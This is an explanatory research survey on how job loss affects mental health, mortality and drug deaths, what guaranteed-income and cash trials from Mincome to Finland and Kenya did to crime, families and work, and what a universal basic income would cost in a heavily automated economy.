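Unemployed people have much worse mental health than people with jobs, and unemployment causes at least part of the gap. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people. People in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs and take longer to find new ones, but this effect is weak. Studies that follow people over time, and studies of events such as factory closures, point to unemployment as a cause.

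Replacing lost income in full would reduce the share with problems from 34% to 25% if lost income caused half of that 18-point gap, and would not reduce it if lost income caused none. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more harm in countries with weak protection for the unemployed or very unequal incomes, which suggests that money matters. But *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), which combined 104 studies, found that the size of unemployment benefits made no difference to the harm.

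Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left during a mass layoff in the early or mid-1980s. In the year after the layoff, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10% to 15% higher. If an increase of that size lasted for life, it would shorten the life expectancy of a man who lost his job at 40 by 1 to 1.5 years. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age had little or no extra risk.

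Lack of work cannot explain much of the extra risk of death decades later, because by then the men were about as likely to have a job as anyone else. But they earned 15% to 20% less. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower pay could account for 50% to 75% of the long-run rise in deaths, and less stable pay for another 20% to 25%. This relies on the usual link between low earnings and early death being causal, which is only partly true because illness also reduces earnings. Their calculation is still the best evidence that a secure income could prevent some of the deaths.

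European studies found smaller effects or none. Swedish men who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed had a higher death rate for up to four years, while a Finnish study found no increase. Europeans usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job, and tend to lose less pay.

Free time does not seem to raise death rates. The economist Christopher Ruhm found that overall death rates in the United States tend to fall during recessions. Sullivan and von Wachter explain that the average worker in a recession has more time for healthy activities and loses little lifetime income, whereas the laid-off men they studied in Pennsylvania lost a great deal of income and gained no lasting free time. An automated economy with a generous income guarantee would give people the free time without the loss of income, but it would last for life rather than a year or two.

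### Robots and deaths from drugs

American areas that adopted more robots had more drug deaths. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) found that automation between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among people aged 45 to 54. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each extra robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men of that age and about 4 more per 100,000 women.

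Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that between 2005 and 2011 an extra 1.3 robots per 1,000 workers raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days on which people reported poor mental health by 15%. Suicide rose in some groups in the first study but showed no clear change in this one, so the evidence on drugs is firmer than the evidence on suicide. But it comes from the years of the American opioid epidemic, and the same job losses might have killed fewer people in a country with fewer opioids.

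Germany uses more robots than the United States, but Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on mental health in Germany. Robots did not cause disruptive job losses there, because employers retrained many of the affected workers and service jobs grew. This suggests that Americans suffered from losing jobs, or from the fear of losing them, rather than from working alongside machines. But another study of similar German data found that robots worsened mental health.

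*Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* (Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien) reports that automation in the United States did less harm where government support was more generous and community ties were stronger. This is some evidence that money and social ties both protect people, although generous states also differ in many other ways.

### Work or cash in a refugee camp

The best test of whether people need work or just money comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017, and Bangladesh does not let them take formal jobs. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 and randomly assigned groups of five neighbours to work, cash or neither.

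The work group marked picture sheets four times a day to record what their neighbours were doing, such as eating, praying or sitting idle. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for eight weeks, and paid an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group got the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the comparison group got 50 taka for the same survey. The 450 taka was enough to roughly double what a refugee could consume.

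Work improved people's well-being more than cash did. Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21, while cash raised it by 0.06, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of people with depression was about 10 percentage points lower in the work group than in the comparison group. The work group also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Life satisfaction, however, rose significantly with both work and cash.

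After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked what pay they would accept. About two-thirds were willing to work the extra week unpaid, and more than half preferred unpaid work to 200 taka for answering a short survey. An economist who thinks of work as a burden that wages make up for would not expect this.

The clearest change was that workers, mainly the men, felt more valuable to their families. Men who received only cash rated their own value to the family slightly lower than before and were slightly more depressed. Women benefited from both cash and work. Most of Jahoda's latent functions do not explain the gains from work. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts, to add structure, made no difference. Work did not noticeably change how people spent the rest of the day, and people who had been idle for longer before the trial did not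 benefit more.

These results suggest that an income guarantee would leave some of the harm in place, especially among men who feel they should provide for a family. They also weaken the idea that joblessness stops hurting once it is common. Only 11% of the people sampled in the camp had worked in the previous month, yet work still helped. But most of them had grown up in a society where men worked, and a generation that never expected to have jobs might feel differently.

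Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other places. The refugees had fled massacres, could not leave the camps freely and had little to do. The work was light and lasted only two months. People in a rich automated country would have far more ways to fill their time, so work would probably add less to their lives.

### When not working is normal

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to follow people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. These people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after, while people who retired from a job reported little change. The economists concluded that unemployed people feel better when they retire because nobody expects them to work any more.

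Unemployed people become more content when they retire, which is a serious problem for Jahoda's theory. Paul and colleagues found that retired people lack the latent functions of work almost as much as unemployed people do, but are less short of money. If people needed the latent functions to be content, retirement should not have helped so much. However, a pension is also safe for life and doesn't depend on applying for jobs, so some of the improvement may come from security. Retired people can also look back on a working life, which a 25-year-old who never found a job cannot do.

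Like a pension, an income guarantee would be permanent and unconditional. Whether it brought the same relief would depend on whether people saw its recipients as pensioners or as unemployed. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured attitudes toward the unemployed in Switzerland by how each community voted in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. Unemployed people were less satisfied with life where more voters had supported the cut, but they also found jobs faster there.

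If attitudes follow circumstances, unemployment should hurt less where it is common, as Jahoda and colleagues suspected it did in Marienthal. Andrew Clark found that in Britain in the 1990s, unemployed people, particularly men, were less distressed if many others in their region were out of work, or if their partner was. Those who were less upset by losing their jobs were also more likely to still be unemployed a year later.

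Other researchers have not found the same pattern. Daniel Oesch and Oliver Lipps followed people in Germany and Switzerland and found that unemployment hurt people just as much in regions where it was high. The 2005 review of 104 studies also found that the unemployment rate made no difference. None of this research covers a place where most adults were out of work, and an unemployment rate of 15% may be far too low to change what people expect of each other.

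Long unemployment might instead make people value work more. Mlynek, Muehlboeck and Steiber (2025) describe two possibilities for young people. A long spell without work could become a way of life and weaken their wish to work for reasons other than pay, or it could make them more aware of what a job gives them besides money. *Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research that links long spells to a loss of control and withdrawal from other people. This withdrawal could look like contentment in a survey of job-seekers, because people who have withdrawn would no longer be looking for work.

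### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Between October 2020 and March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped to design the trial and describe it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, health and similar traits, and chose at random which member of each pair started four months earlier. After about eight weeks of training, some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, while most joined a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after gardens and helped elderly residents.

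Everyone who was offered a job accepted it, although people could refuse without losing their benefits. When Kasy and Lehner compared the two groups in February 2021, the early starters had an average monthly income of €1,280, while those still waiting had €888. The early starters also reported greater well-being and scored higher on an index of Jahoda's latent functions and money (0.68 versus 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1). Most of the improvement was in activity, social recognition and financial strain. Anxiety and depression did not change significantly, but only about 43 people completed the survey, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

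This trial cannot show whether the work or the money helped, because participants got both. But one result hints that status matters. People who had just begun their training, and whose income had not yet risen, already rated their social status higher than similar unemployed people in nearby towns did. The promise of a job seems to have been enough to raise their status in their own eyes, though only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey.

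The scheme reduced long-term unemployment in the area by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of working-age adults, with no sign that it took jobs from other people. Over the three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. They also spent 17% more days in unsubsidised jobs. Public spending per person rose by 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month. Up to the end of 2022, the extra cost was about the same as participants' extra income.

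It is less clear whether such jobs would still satisfy people if a machine could renovate the furniture better. Hussam and colleagues cite research in which 94% of workers in jobs that sociologists had called useless or alienating found their work meaningful. But those workers had employers who needed them, and people might lose that feeling if they knew the government had invented the task to keep them busy.

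### Bad jobs and free time

Work can also damage people's health. Private employers in the United States reported more than 5,000 deaths and 2.8 million injuries and illnesses from work in 2019. Gihleb and colleagues found that the same increase in robots that raised deaths from drugs and alcohol also reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers. Automation may therefore improve the health of people who keep their jobs while harming the health of those who lose them.

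Some jobs also provide few of the benefits that Jahoda described. *Is Any Job Better Than No Job?*, by Beck, Warren and Lyonette, extends her account to underemployed people. The psychologist Peter Butterworth and colleagues followed more than 7,000 Australians and found that unemployed people who moved into insecure, stressful jobs had worse mental health afterwards than those who stayed unemployed. Putting everyone into any available job could therefore do more harm than paying them to stay at home.

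People without jobs fill some of their time with useful activities, but they also sleep more and watch more television. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied how Americans spent the hours they no longer worked after 2008. About half went on leisure, mainly sleep and television, and about 30% on housework, repairs and similar tasks. Smaller shares went on childcare, education and health, and only about 1% on looking for work. Most of these people had also lost income, and they expected to work again, so they had less money and less reason to take up something new.

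Homemakers are a more promising example. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between homemakers and employed people in the latent functions of work, though the estimates favoured employment. Caring for a family can evidently provide much of what a job does, but not everyone has a family to care for.

Knabe, Schöb and colleagues asked Germans how they had felt during each part of the previous day. Unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and felt worse while doing the same things. But their average mood over the whole day was about the same, because they spent more time on activities they enjoyed while employed people were at work. They were unhappier about being unemployed than about how they spent the day, which fits the German results on retirement.

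People may also need very little paid work to get most of its benefits. Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues followed about 70,000 British adults and found that people who moved from no paid work into a job of up to eight hours a week had about a 30% lower risk of poor mental health. Working longer brought no further improvement. Some people may have taken a job because they already felt better, so the true effect may be smaller. But the refugees in Bangladesh also benefited from a job of about eight hours a week. If automation left only enough work for a fifth of adults to have a 40-hour job, sharing it equally would give every adult eight hours a week, provided that most people could do the remaining jobs.

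## What have guaranteed incomes done to crime, families and work?

An income guarantee assures people a minimum income whether or not they work. No country has permanently given everyone enough to live on, but governments and charities have tried smaller versions since 1968. Oil dividends, casino profits and lottery prizes also show how people respond to money they did not have to work for. In most of these cases, the money changed crime, marriage and work less than supporters or opponents of basic income expected. The main exception was among poor teenagers who lost payments they had relied on.

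### Crime in a Canadian town

The most encouraging result on crime comes from Dauphin, a farming town in Manitoba. From December 1974 to the end of 1977, the Mincome experiment offered everyone there a negative income tax, an income guarantee whose payments shrink as earnings rise. A family of four with no earnings got the equivalent of 19,500 Canadian dollars a year in 2014 prices, about half the median household income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so a family that earned 20,000 dollars still got 9,500. About a fifth of the 12,000 people in and around the town received payments during the experiment.

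*The Impact of an Experimental Guaranteed Income on Crime and Violence* (Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons, 2020) compares Dauphin with about 15 other Prairie towns between 1972 and 1980. While the payments lasted, Dauphin had about 1,400 fewer reported crimes a year per 100,000 people than the other towns' trends would predict. Dauphin's average over the period was about 8,000. Violent crime was lower by about 350 per 100,000, against an average of 600, and property crime also fell.

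It would be surprising if paying a fifth of a town's residents cut its violence by a third or more. In a town of about 9,000 people, 350 per 100,000 is only about 30 incidents a year, so a change in policing or a few violent people moving away could explain much of the fall. This is hard to rule out because only one town received payments.

Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons suspect that the payments reduced domestic violence. About nine in ten violent crimes in Dauphin in the early 1970s were assaults, and many of those were probably domestic. A secure income could mean fewer quarrels about money, and it gives a woman the means to leave a violent husband. The explanation is plausible, but the police figures do not separate domestic violence from other assaults.

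Other early evidence on crime is weak. A preliminary analysis of payments in Seattle and Denver found little effect on crime. In the Namibian village of Otjivero, where churches paid residents a small monthly grant in 2008, recorded crime fell by 42%, but the study had no comparison village.

### Dividends from oil and a casino

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund. The dividend averages about $1,500 a person and reached $3,269 in 2008. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020), in *Universal Cash and Crime*, studied Anchorage police records from 2000 to 2016. Because almost everyone gets the money, they had no unpaid group to study, so they compared the days after the payment with other days.

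Incidents of substance abuse rose 14% on the day after Alaska's dividend payment and 10% over the next four weeks. Property crime fell 8%, and violence did not change. A 10% rise over four weeks adds less than 1% to a year's total, and *Universal Cash and Crime* estimates that the extra incidents cost a very small part of the sum paid out. Because this method measures what happens when cash arrives, it can't show whether Alaskans commit less crime all year because they can count on the dividend.

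The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared part of its casino's profits equally among its members since 1996. Early payments were about $6,000 a year per adult. Researchers were already following 1,420 local children, 350 of them American Indian, who were 9, 11 or 13 years old in 1993. In families that received the payments, the youngest group had the extra income for six years of childhood and the oldest for two. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2008), in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, compared the gap between younger and older children in these families with the same gap among their non-Indian neighbours, who got no payments.

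In the published version of the study, Akee and colleagues estimate that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households reduced the chance that a 16- or 17-year-old would commit a minor crime by 22% and added about a year of schooling by age 21. Parents did not work less, and they got on better with their children. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programmes, reports that children had fewer psychiatric symptoms when the payments lifted their families out of poverty. The casino payments are among the closest natural experiments to a basic income, because they were permanent and reached a whole community. But the casino also brought jobs, which may have helped in ways that money alone would not.

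### Losing payments at 18

The best evidence that income prevents crime comes from people in the United States who lost Supplemental Security Income (SSI). The program pays poor families with a disabled child, including many children with conditions such as ADHD. A law passed in August 1996 made officials reassess recipients at 18 under stricter adult rules. Nearly 90% of those who turned 18 just after the law passed had a review, compared with almost none of those who turned 18 just before. People who lost their payments got almost $10,000 a year less than those who kept them.

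Deshpande and Mueller-Smith's *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* followed both groups for two decades. People who turned 18 just after the law faced an average of 2.21 criminal charges, compared with 2.04 for those who turned 18 just before it. The law raised the share who lost their payments by 36 percentage points, so the difference of 0.17 charges implies almost half an extra charge for each person who lost payments because of the law (0.17/0.36), an increase of more than a fifth.

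Losing SSI raised charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and prostitution, by 60%, and other charges by only 10%. It raised the chance of being in prison in any given year from 4.7% to 7.6%. It led some people to take steady work, but led about twice as many to commit crimes for money.

After ten to fifteen years, the gap in imprisonment was as wide as ever, perhaps because a criminal record made legal work hard to find. The gap in SSI receipt had narrowed a lot by then, because many people in the group that had kept SSI later lost it for other reasons. The government saved about $49,000 for each person it removed and spent $41,000 of that on police, courts and prisons. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith put the harm to victims at another $85,600.

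Lost cash may not explain the whole effect. Some people also lost health insurance, and people on SSI had a reason to stay out of prison, because the benefit ends for anyone jailed for more than a year.

### Lottery winners and unemployed Finns

Winning money does not seem to reduce crime. Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched about 280,000 Swedish lottery players to conviction records. They compared players with the same chance of each prize, such as those holding the same number of tickets, so only luck decided who won more. They estimated that a $100,000 prize raised the share convicted within seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77%. That rise could be chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 0.11 points, or about 3% of the average.

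The researchers found a similar result for prison terms among almost 1.2 million Americans who won $600 or more between 2011 and 2014. They found no fall in crime among players with very low incomes or a high predicted risk of offending, or among winners' children, although the Swedish estimate for children does not rule out a fall of up to 9%.

American men in the bottom tenth of incomes are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence within five years as men in the top tenth. In Sweden they are 20 times as likely. The lottery results suggest that adults' current lack of money explains little of this gap. Poverty in childhood, poor schooling and addiction may explain more, and receiving money in middle age does not undo them.

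In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government tested a basic income by paying €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58, while 173,222 others stayed on ordinary benefits. The recipients kept the money if they found a job and no longer had to prove that they were looking for one. Aaltonen, Kaila and Nix (2025), in *The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization*, found that police suspected about 20% of each group of a crime over the two years. They can rule out a fall of more than about 5%. Recipients were also as likely as the others to be victims of crime.

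However, €560 was roughly what the others already received in benefits. For people who stayed unemployed, the main change was fewer forms and interviews and no compulsory programmes. The trial is therefore a good test of whether free time causes crime, though a poor test of whether money prevents it. Danish claimants committed less crime when they had to take part in activities such as training. Finland dropped such requirements for its recipients, and crime did not rise.

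Cesarini and colleagues suggest that other studies found larger effects because the payments came with conditions. People who can lose a benefit by committing a crime have a reason not to, and a lottery prize has no such condition. But the need for money probably matters too. The teenagers removed from SSI lost most of their income, whereas most lottery winners could already pay for food and rent. The American winners were also about 45 on average, although the researchers found no larger effect among younger ones.

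On this evidence, a guaranteed income would prevent little crime in a country that already has decent benefits, but could prevent a lot of theft in one where people would otherwise have nothing. Mass unemployment would put many more people in the position of the SSI teenagers.

### Did payments break up marriages in Seattle and Denver?

Between 1968 and 1982, the US government ran four experiments with negative income taxes, mainly to find out how much less people would work. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled about 4,800 families and assigned them at random to payments, job training, both or neither. The payments guaranteed a couple with two children between $3,800 and $5,600 a year, when the median family income was $10,300. Most recipients were paid for three years, others for five, and a few were promised payments for 20.

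In 1977 Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma reported that couples who got guaranteed-income payments had split up about twice as often as couples who got nothing. Their final report, in 1983, put the increase at 40% to 60% for white and black couples and found no effect for Hispanic couples. The increase surprised researchers. Existing welfare paid single mothers and gave most couples nothing, so they had expected that paying couples too would help keep them together.

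*Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) describes the finding's political consequences. President Carter wanted to extend cash payments to poor two-parent families, partly to stop welfare from splitting them up. At the hearings, Senator Daniel Moynihan told the welfare secretary that the experiment cast doubt on whether the payments would do that. Congress did not pass the plan. Gilbert Steiner, who reviewed the hearings four years later, concluded that the Seattle and Denver evidence had persuaded key politicians that an affordable guaranteed income would harm family stability. Charles Murray and other critics of welfare cited the evidence throughout the 1980s.

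Cain and Wissoker reanalysed the data and found a much smaller effect. The original researchers had combined couples who got only payments with couples who also got job training, which can itself affect a marriage, for example by making a wife less dependent on her husband's pay. When Cain and Wissoker used every year of the data and looked only at couples who got payments without training, 14% more split up than in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. After correcting for two biases, they estimated that the lasting effect was below 5%.

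One bias came from families who dropped out of the study. About 20% of the comparison couples left, compared with 12% of those getting payments. A separated wife had a good reason to stay in the study only if it was paying her. Suppose payments have no effect, and 24 out of 100 couples in each group split up. If 8 of the separated comparison couples are among the 20 who leave, researchers see 16 break-ups among the remaining 80, or 20%. If all 24 separated couples getting payments stay, researchers see 24 break-ups among the remaining 88, or 27%. The payments would then appear to raise break-ups by more than a third.

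The second source of bias was that the payments were temporary. A wife who was going to leave anyway had a reason to do it before the payments ended, so an experiment makes separations happen earlier even if their total number does not change.

The results by payment level are also odd. On the five-year plans, break-ups among white couples rose 82% with the lowest guarantee and only 14% with the highest, even though the lowest guarantee gave a separated mother no more money than she could already get from welfare. Groeneveld and colleagues suggested that she might have known more about the new payments than about welfare, or found them easier to claim and less shameful. Cain and Wissoker replied that ignorance and paperwork might delay a separation but would rarely prevent one, and that there was no direct evidence about shame.

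Hannan and Tuma defended their findings in 1990, and the dispute never fully ended. Only 518 couples, spread over 11 plans, got payments without training, so the experiment was too small to measure the effect well. Cain and Wissoker's criticisms are strong enough that the experiment doesn't prove a guaranteed income breaks up marriages.

### Marriage, births and violence at home

Lotteries give better evidence on marriage because they involve many more people. Cesarini and three colleagues found that Swedish men who won large prizes were more likely to marry, less likely to divorce and had more children. The only clear effect on women who won was a temporary rise in divorce. This suggests that money makes men more attractive as partners and makes it easier for women to leave a marriage. A payment to everybody probably would not produce the same rise in marriage, but women would still be able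 to afford to leave.

Sarah Cowan and Kiara Douds found that births in Alaska rose somewhat in the year or two after the state paid larger dividends, mainly among disadvantaged women. These women may have had children earlier than they otherwise would have, and the effects of a dividend of about $1,500 are weak evidence of how families would respond to a full income.

In a trial in Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found that cash grants to poor households reduced physical violence against wives, whether the husband or the wife received the money. Brazilian unemployment benefits did not have this effect, possibly because they also kept men at home for longer.

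### Do people stop working?

People who get a guaranteed income usually work slightly less. The economist Philip Robins compared the four American experiments and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Later schemes have had similar or smaller effects.

| Scheme | Payment | Who received it | Comparison group | Effect on paid work |
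|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, since 1982 | About $1,500 a year, permanent | Almost all residents | A weighted mix of other states | No change in employment, more part-time work |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people | 173,222 people on ordinary benefits | Minimal |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22 a month for 2 or 12 years, or about $500 at once | Adults in 195 villages | 100 villages | No fall overall, shift to self-employment |
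| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 people on low incomes | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 122 people living alone | 1,580 people | None |

Sam Altman helped fund the trial, which the research group OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. Recipients worked about 70 fewer hours a year, close to the drop Robins found for husbands in the 1970s, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that more than half of the recipients' extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Recipients' physical health did not improve, and some of the gains in well-being shrank after the first year.

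In Germany, economists at the research institute DIW Berlin found that people who got €1,200 a month still worked about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. The recipients changed jobs more often, saved more and were more satisfied with their lives, and their mental health improved. They were aged 21 to 40, had middle incomes, and had volunteered along with more than two million others. They may have benefited more than the Americans because they had fewer debts and nobody else to support, but with 122 recipients the estimates are less precise.

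Researchers have also reported gains from smaller American pilots. In Stockton, California, 131 people received $500 a month for two years. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023) compared them with 200 others and found that the recipients had steadier incomes and less distress, at least in the first year, before the pandemic.

Alaska pays a yearly dividend to almost every resident. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began in 1982. The dividend did not change the share of people with jobs, and it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Their explanation is that some people wanted to work less, but residents' extra spending created jobs in local shops and services. A trial that pays a few hundred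 people scattered across a state cannot detect such an effect.

Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, argues that the dividend differs fundamentally from a UBI. The dividend pays out part of the return on oil money the state has saved, and it is too small to live on.

Iran's scheme was larger. From late 2010 the government replaced subsidies on fuel and bread with a monthly payment to almost the whole population, worth nearly 30% of the median household's income at first. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no general fall in work. Inflation eroded most of the payment's value within a few years.

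Studies of lottery winners show how people respond to larger sums than any guaranteed-income trial has paid. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, estimate that Swedish winners earn about 11 kronor less over their lifetimes for every 100 kronor they win. An American study by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a larger effect: each extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduced that year's earnings by about 50 cents. A guaranteed income large enough to live on might therefore reduce work a good deal more than the modest payments in the trials did.

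According to Marginal Revolution's *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018), Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, mostly because they were happier with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. In German surveys, unemployment also harmed people's life satisfaction more than their average mood, so a secure income might repair a good part of the damage.

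### Paying everyone, permanently, without jobs

The effects of a payment depend on what people would have had without it. In the Finnish trial, people would otherwise have received another benefit of about the same size, and most participants in the German trial would have lived on their wages. In an economy without jobs, many people would otherwise have only relatives' money or nothing, so the same payment would make a much bigger difference. Trials in rich countries therefore probably understate how much a guarantee would reduce poverty and theft under near-universal automation.

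Under mass unemployment, results about hours of work would matter much less, because few people could choose to work more. How people used the time they gained would matter more. In the OpenResearch trial, most of it went on leisure. Ireland began paying 2,000 randomly chosen artists €325 a week in 2022, and they spent more time on their art than applicants who were not chosen. Unlike artists, most former bookkeepers might not already have something they want to do with their time.

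The gains in well-being are the hardest results to apply to mass unemployment. The German trial gave people €1,200 a month on top of a job, so it cannot show how they would have felt with the money but without the colleagues, status and routine of work. The Finnish trial is closer to that situation because its participants were unemployed. They reported being more satisfied with their lives and less distressed, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey. In the Rohingya refugee camps, where people had almost no chance of a job, paid work improved well-being more than the same amount of cash.

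A permanent payment may also change behaviour more than a temporary one. Few people give up a career for three years of payments, because returning to it would probably be hard. The Kenyan trial tests this by promising some villages 12 years of payments and others two. By the end of the second year, people in both groups had received the same amount, but those promised 12 years had started more businesses. Young people who knew from childhood that they would always have an income might make very different choices about school and family, but no trial in a rich country has run long enough to test this.

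Small trials can't show how a guaranteed income would affect prices. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that when a charity gave about $1,000 to poor households across hundreds of Kenyan villages, local prices barely rose, because shops and workshops had spare capacity to sell more. Prices of software and factory goods might behave the same way in an automated economy. Housing prices might rise more because land would stay scarce, and some of the money could end up with landlords.

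The Seattle and Denver experiment is a poor guide to divorce under a UBI. Its payments depended on family size and income, and the couples lived where welfare already paid mothers who separated. A UBI paid to each adult would not change if a couple separated, though they would then need two homes. None of the trials can show whether more couples would separate because each partner could afford to, or fewer because neither had lost the means to support a family.

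Teenagers who lost SSI still faced more charges and spent more time in prison two decades later, even though they could look for legal work. The same would probably happen in an economy without jobs, so cutting a guarantee once people depend on it could lead to more crime. Governments do cut popular payments. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Alaska's governor halved the state's dividend to about $1,000. Most Alaskans could make up the difference from their wages, but people with no other income could not.

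## What has been proposed for an economy with little paid work?

The guaranteed-income trials drew their money from economies in which most adults worked. Near-universal automation would remove most of the wages that governments tax and make the machines' owners much richer. Proposals for such an economy would give people cash, shares or jobs, and almost all would require governments to find a way to tax or own the machines.

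### What a universal basic income would cost

The best-known proposal is a UBI. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, name Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any task a person can.)

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. That is about 12.5% of 2025 national income (about $26 trillion) and 62% of 2025 federal revenue (about $5.2 trillion).

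The gross cost overstates how much money would change hands, because most people would pay some of it back in tax. If a flat 12.5% tax on all income funded the scheme, someone on $40,000 would pay $5,000 and receive $12,000, while someone on $200,000 would pay $25,000 and also receive $12,000. People with about $96,000, the average income per adult, would break even. But $12,000 is less than the official poverty line for a person living alone, which was $15,650 in 2025. Scrapping existing programmes to pay for the scheme would hurt many people, since the average retired worker already gets about $24,000 a year from Social Security.

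The cost looks very different if machines do most of the work. The table compares the United States in 2025, when workers received about 60% of national income, with two economies in which workers receive 5%. It counts all other income as capital income.

| | US in 2025 | Wages nearly gone, output unchanged | Wages nearly gone, output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $26 trillion | $26 trillion | $52 trillion |
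| Income from capital | $10.4 trillion | $24.7 trillion | $49.4 trillion |
| UBI of $1,000 a month, share of national income | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Tax on capital income to fund the UBI alone | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| Tax on capital income to fund the UBI and match 2025 federal revenue | 81% | 34% | 17% |

The 7% rate is misleadingly low because most federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, much of which would disappear along with wages. The government would need a rate of about 17% to replace all its current revenue and pay the UBI as well. Dynan and colleagues expect the United States to collect about 15% on extra capital income from AI, which would leave it about $1 trillion a year short.

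A payment of $1,000 a month would also be a poor substitute for a salary. Replacing all the lost wages in the doubled economy would take about $4,000 a month for each adult. A tax of about 37% on capital income would cover both that payment and current federal revenue. If output had not grown, replacing the lost wages would take a tax of about 79%. A generous UBI is therefore affordable only if automation makes the country much richer and the government can tax the resulting income.

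Elon Musk expects automation to bring abundance. In a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in November 2023, he predicted that people would have a "universal high income" rather than a basic one, and he repeated the idea at a Paris technology conference in May 2024. He did not explain on either occasion who would pay for it or how much people would get. His remarks are a forecast rather than a policy, and they leave out the hard part, which is how the money would get from the owners of the machines to everyone else.

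A negative income tax pays people less as their earnings rise, so it costs the government less than a universal basic income (UBI) while many people still have jobs. Once hardly anyone earns a wage, nearly everyone gets the full amount and the scheme becomes a UBI without a new law. This may be why *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, recommends putting a negative income tax at the centre of a phased strategy, alongside targeted industrial policy. The paper compared 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour, but an automated multi-agent system evaluated them, so the ranking is only as reliable as that system's evaluations.

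### Why the payment has to grow

A fixed payment would quickly shrink relative to average income in a fast-growing economy. If output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek's scenario of full automation within 20 years, a payment that began at 12.5% of average income would be less than 0.5% of average income two decades later. Recipients could still buy the same food and software, but they would be competing for homes with people whose incomes had grown 27-fold.

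The size of the payment also depends on what it is tied to. A payment of $1,000 a month would fall to about $170 if it followed total wages as the economy moved from the first column of the table to the last. It would rise to $2,000 if it followed national income and to about $4,750 if it followed capital income. Growiec and colleagues, whose 2026 survey covers most of the instruments proposed for such an economy, favour a UBI that follows capital income and is funded by taxes on that income. With a constant tax rate, the revenue and the payments would then rise together. They warn that capital owners would have good reason to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly.

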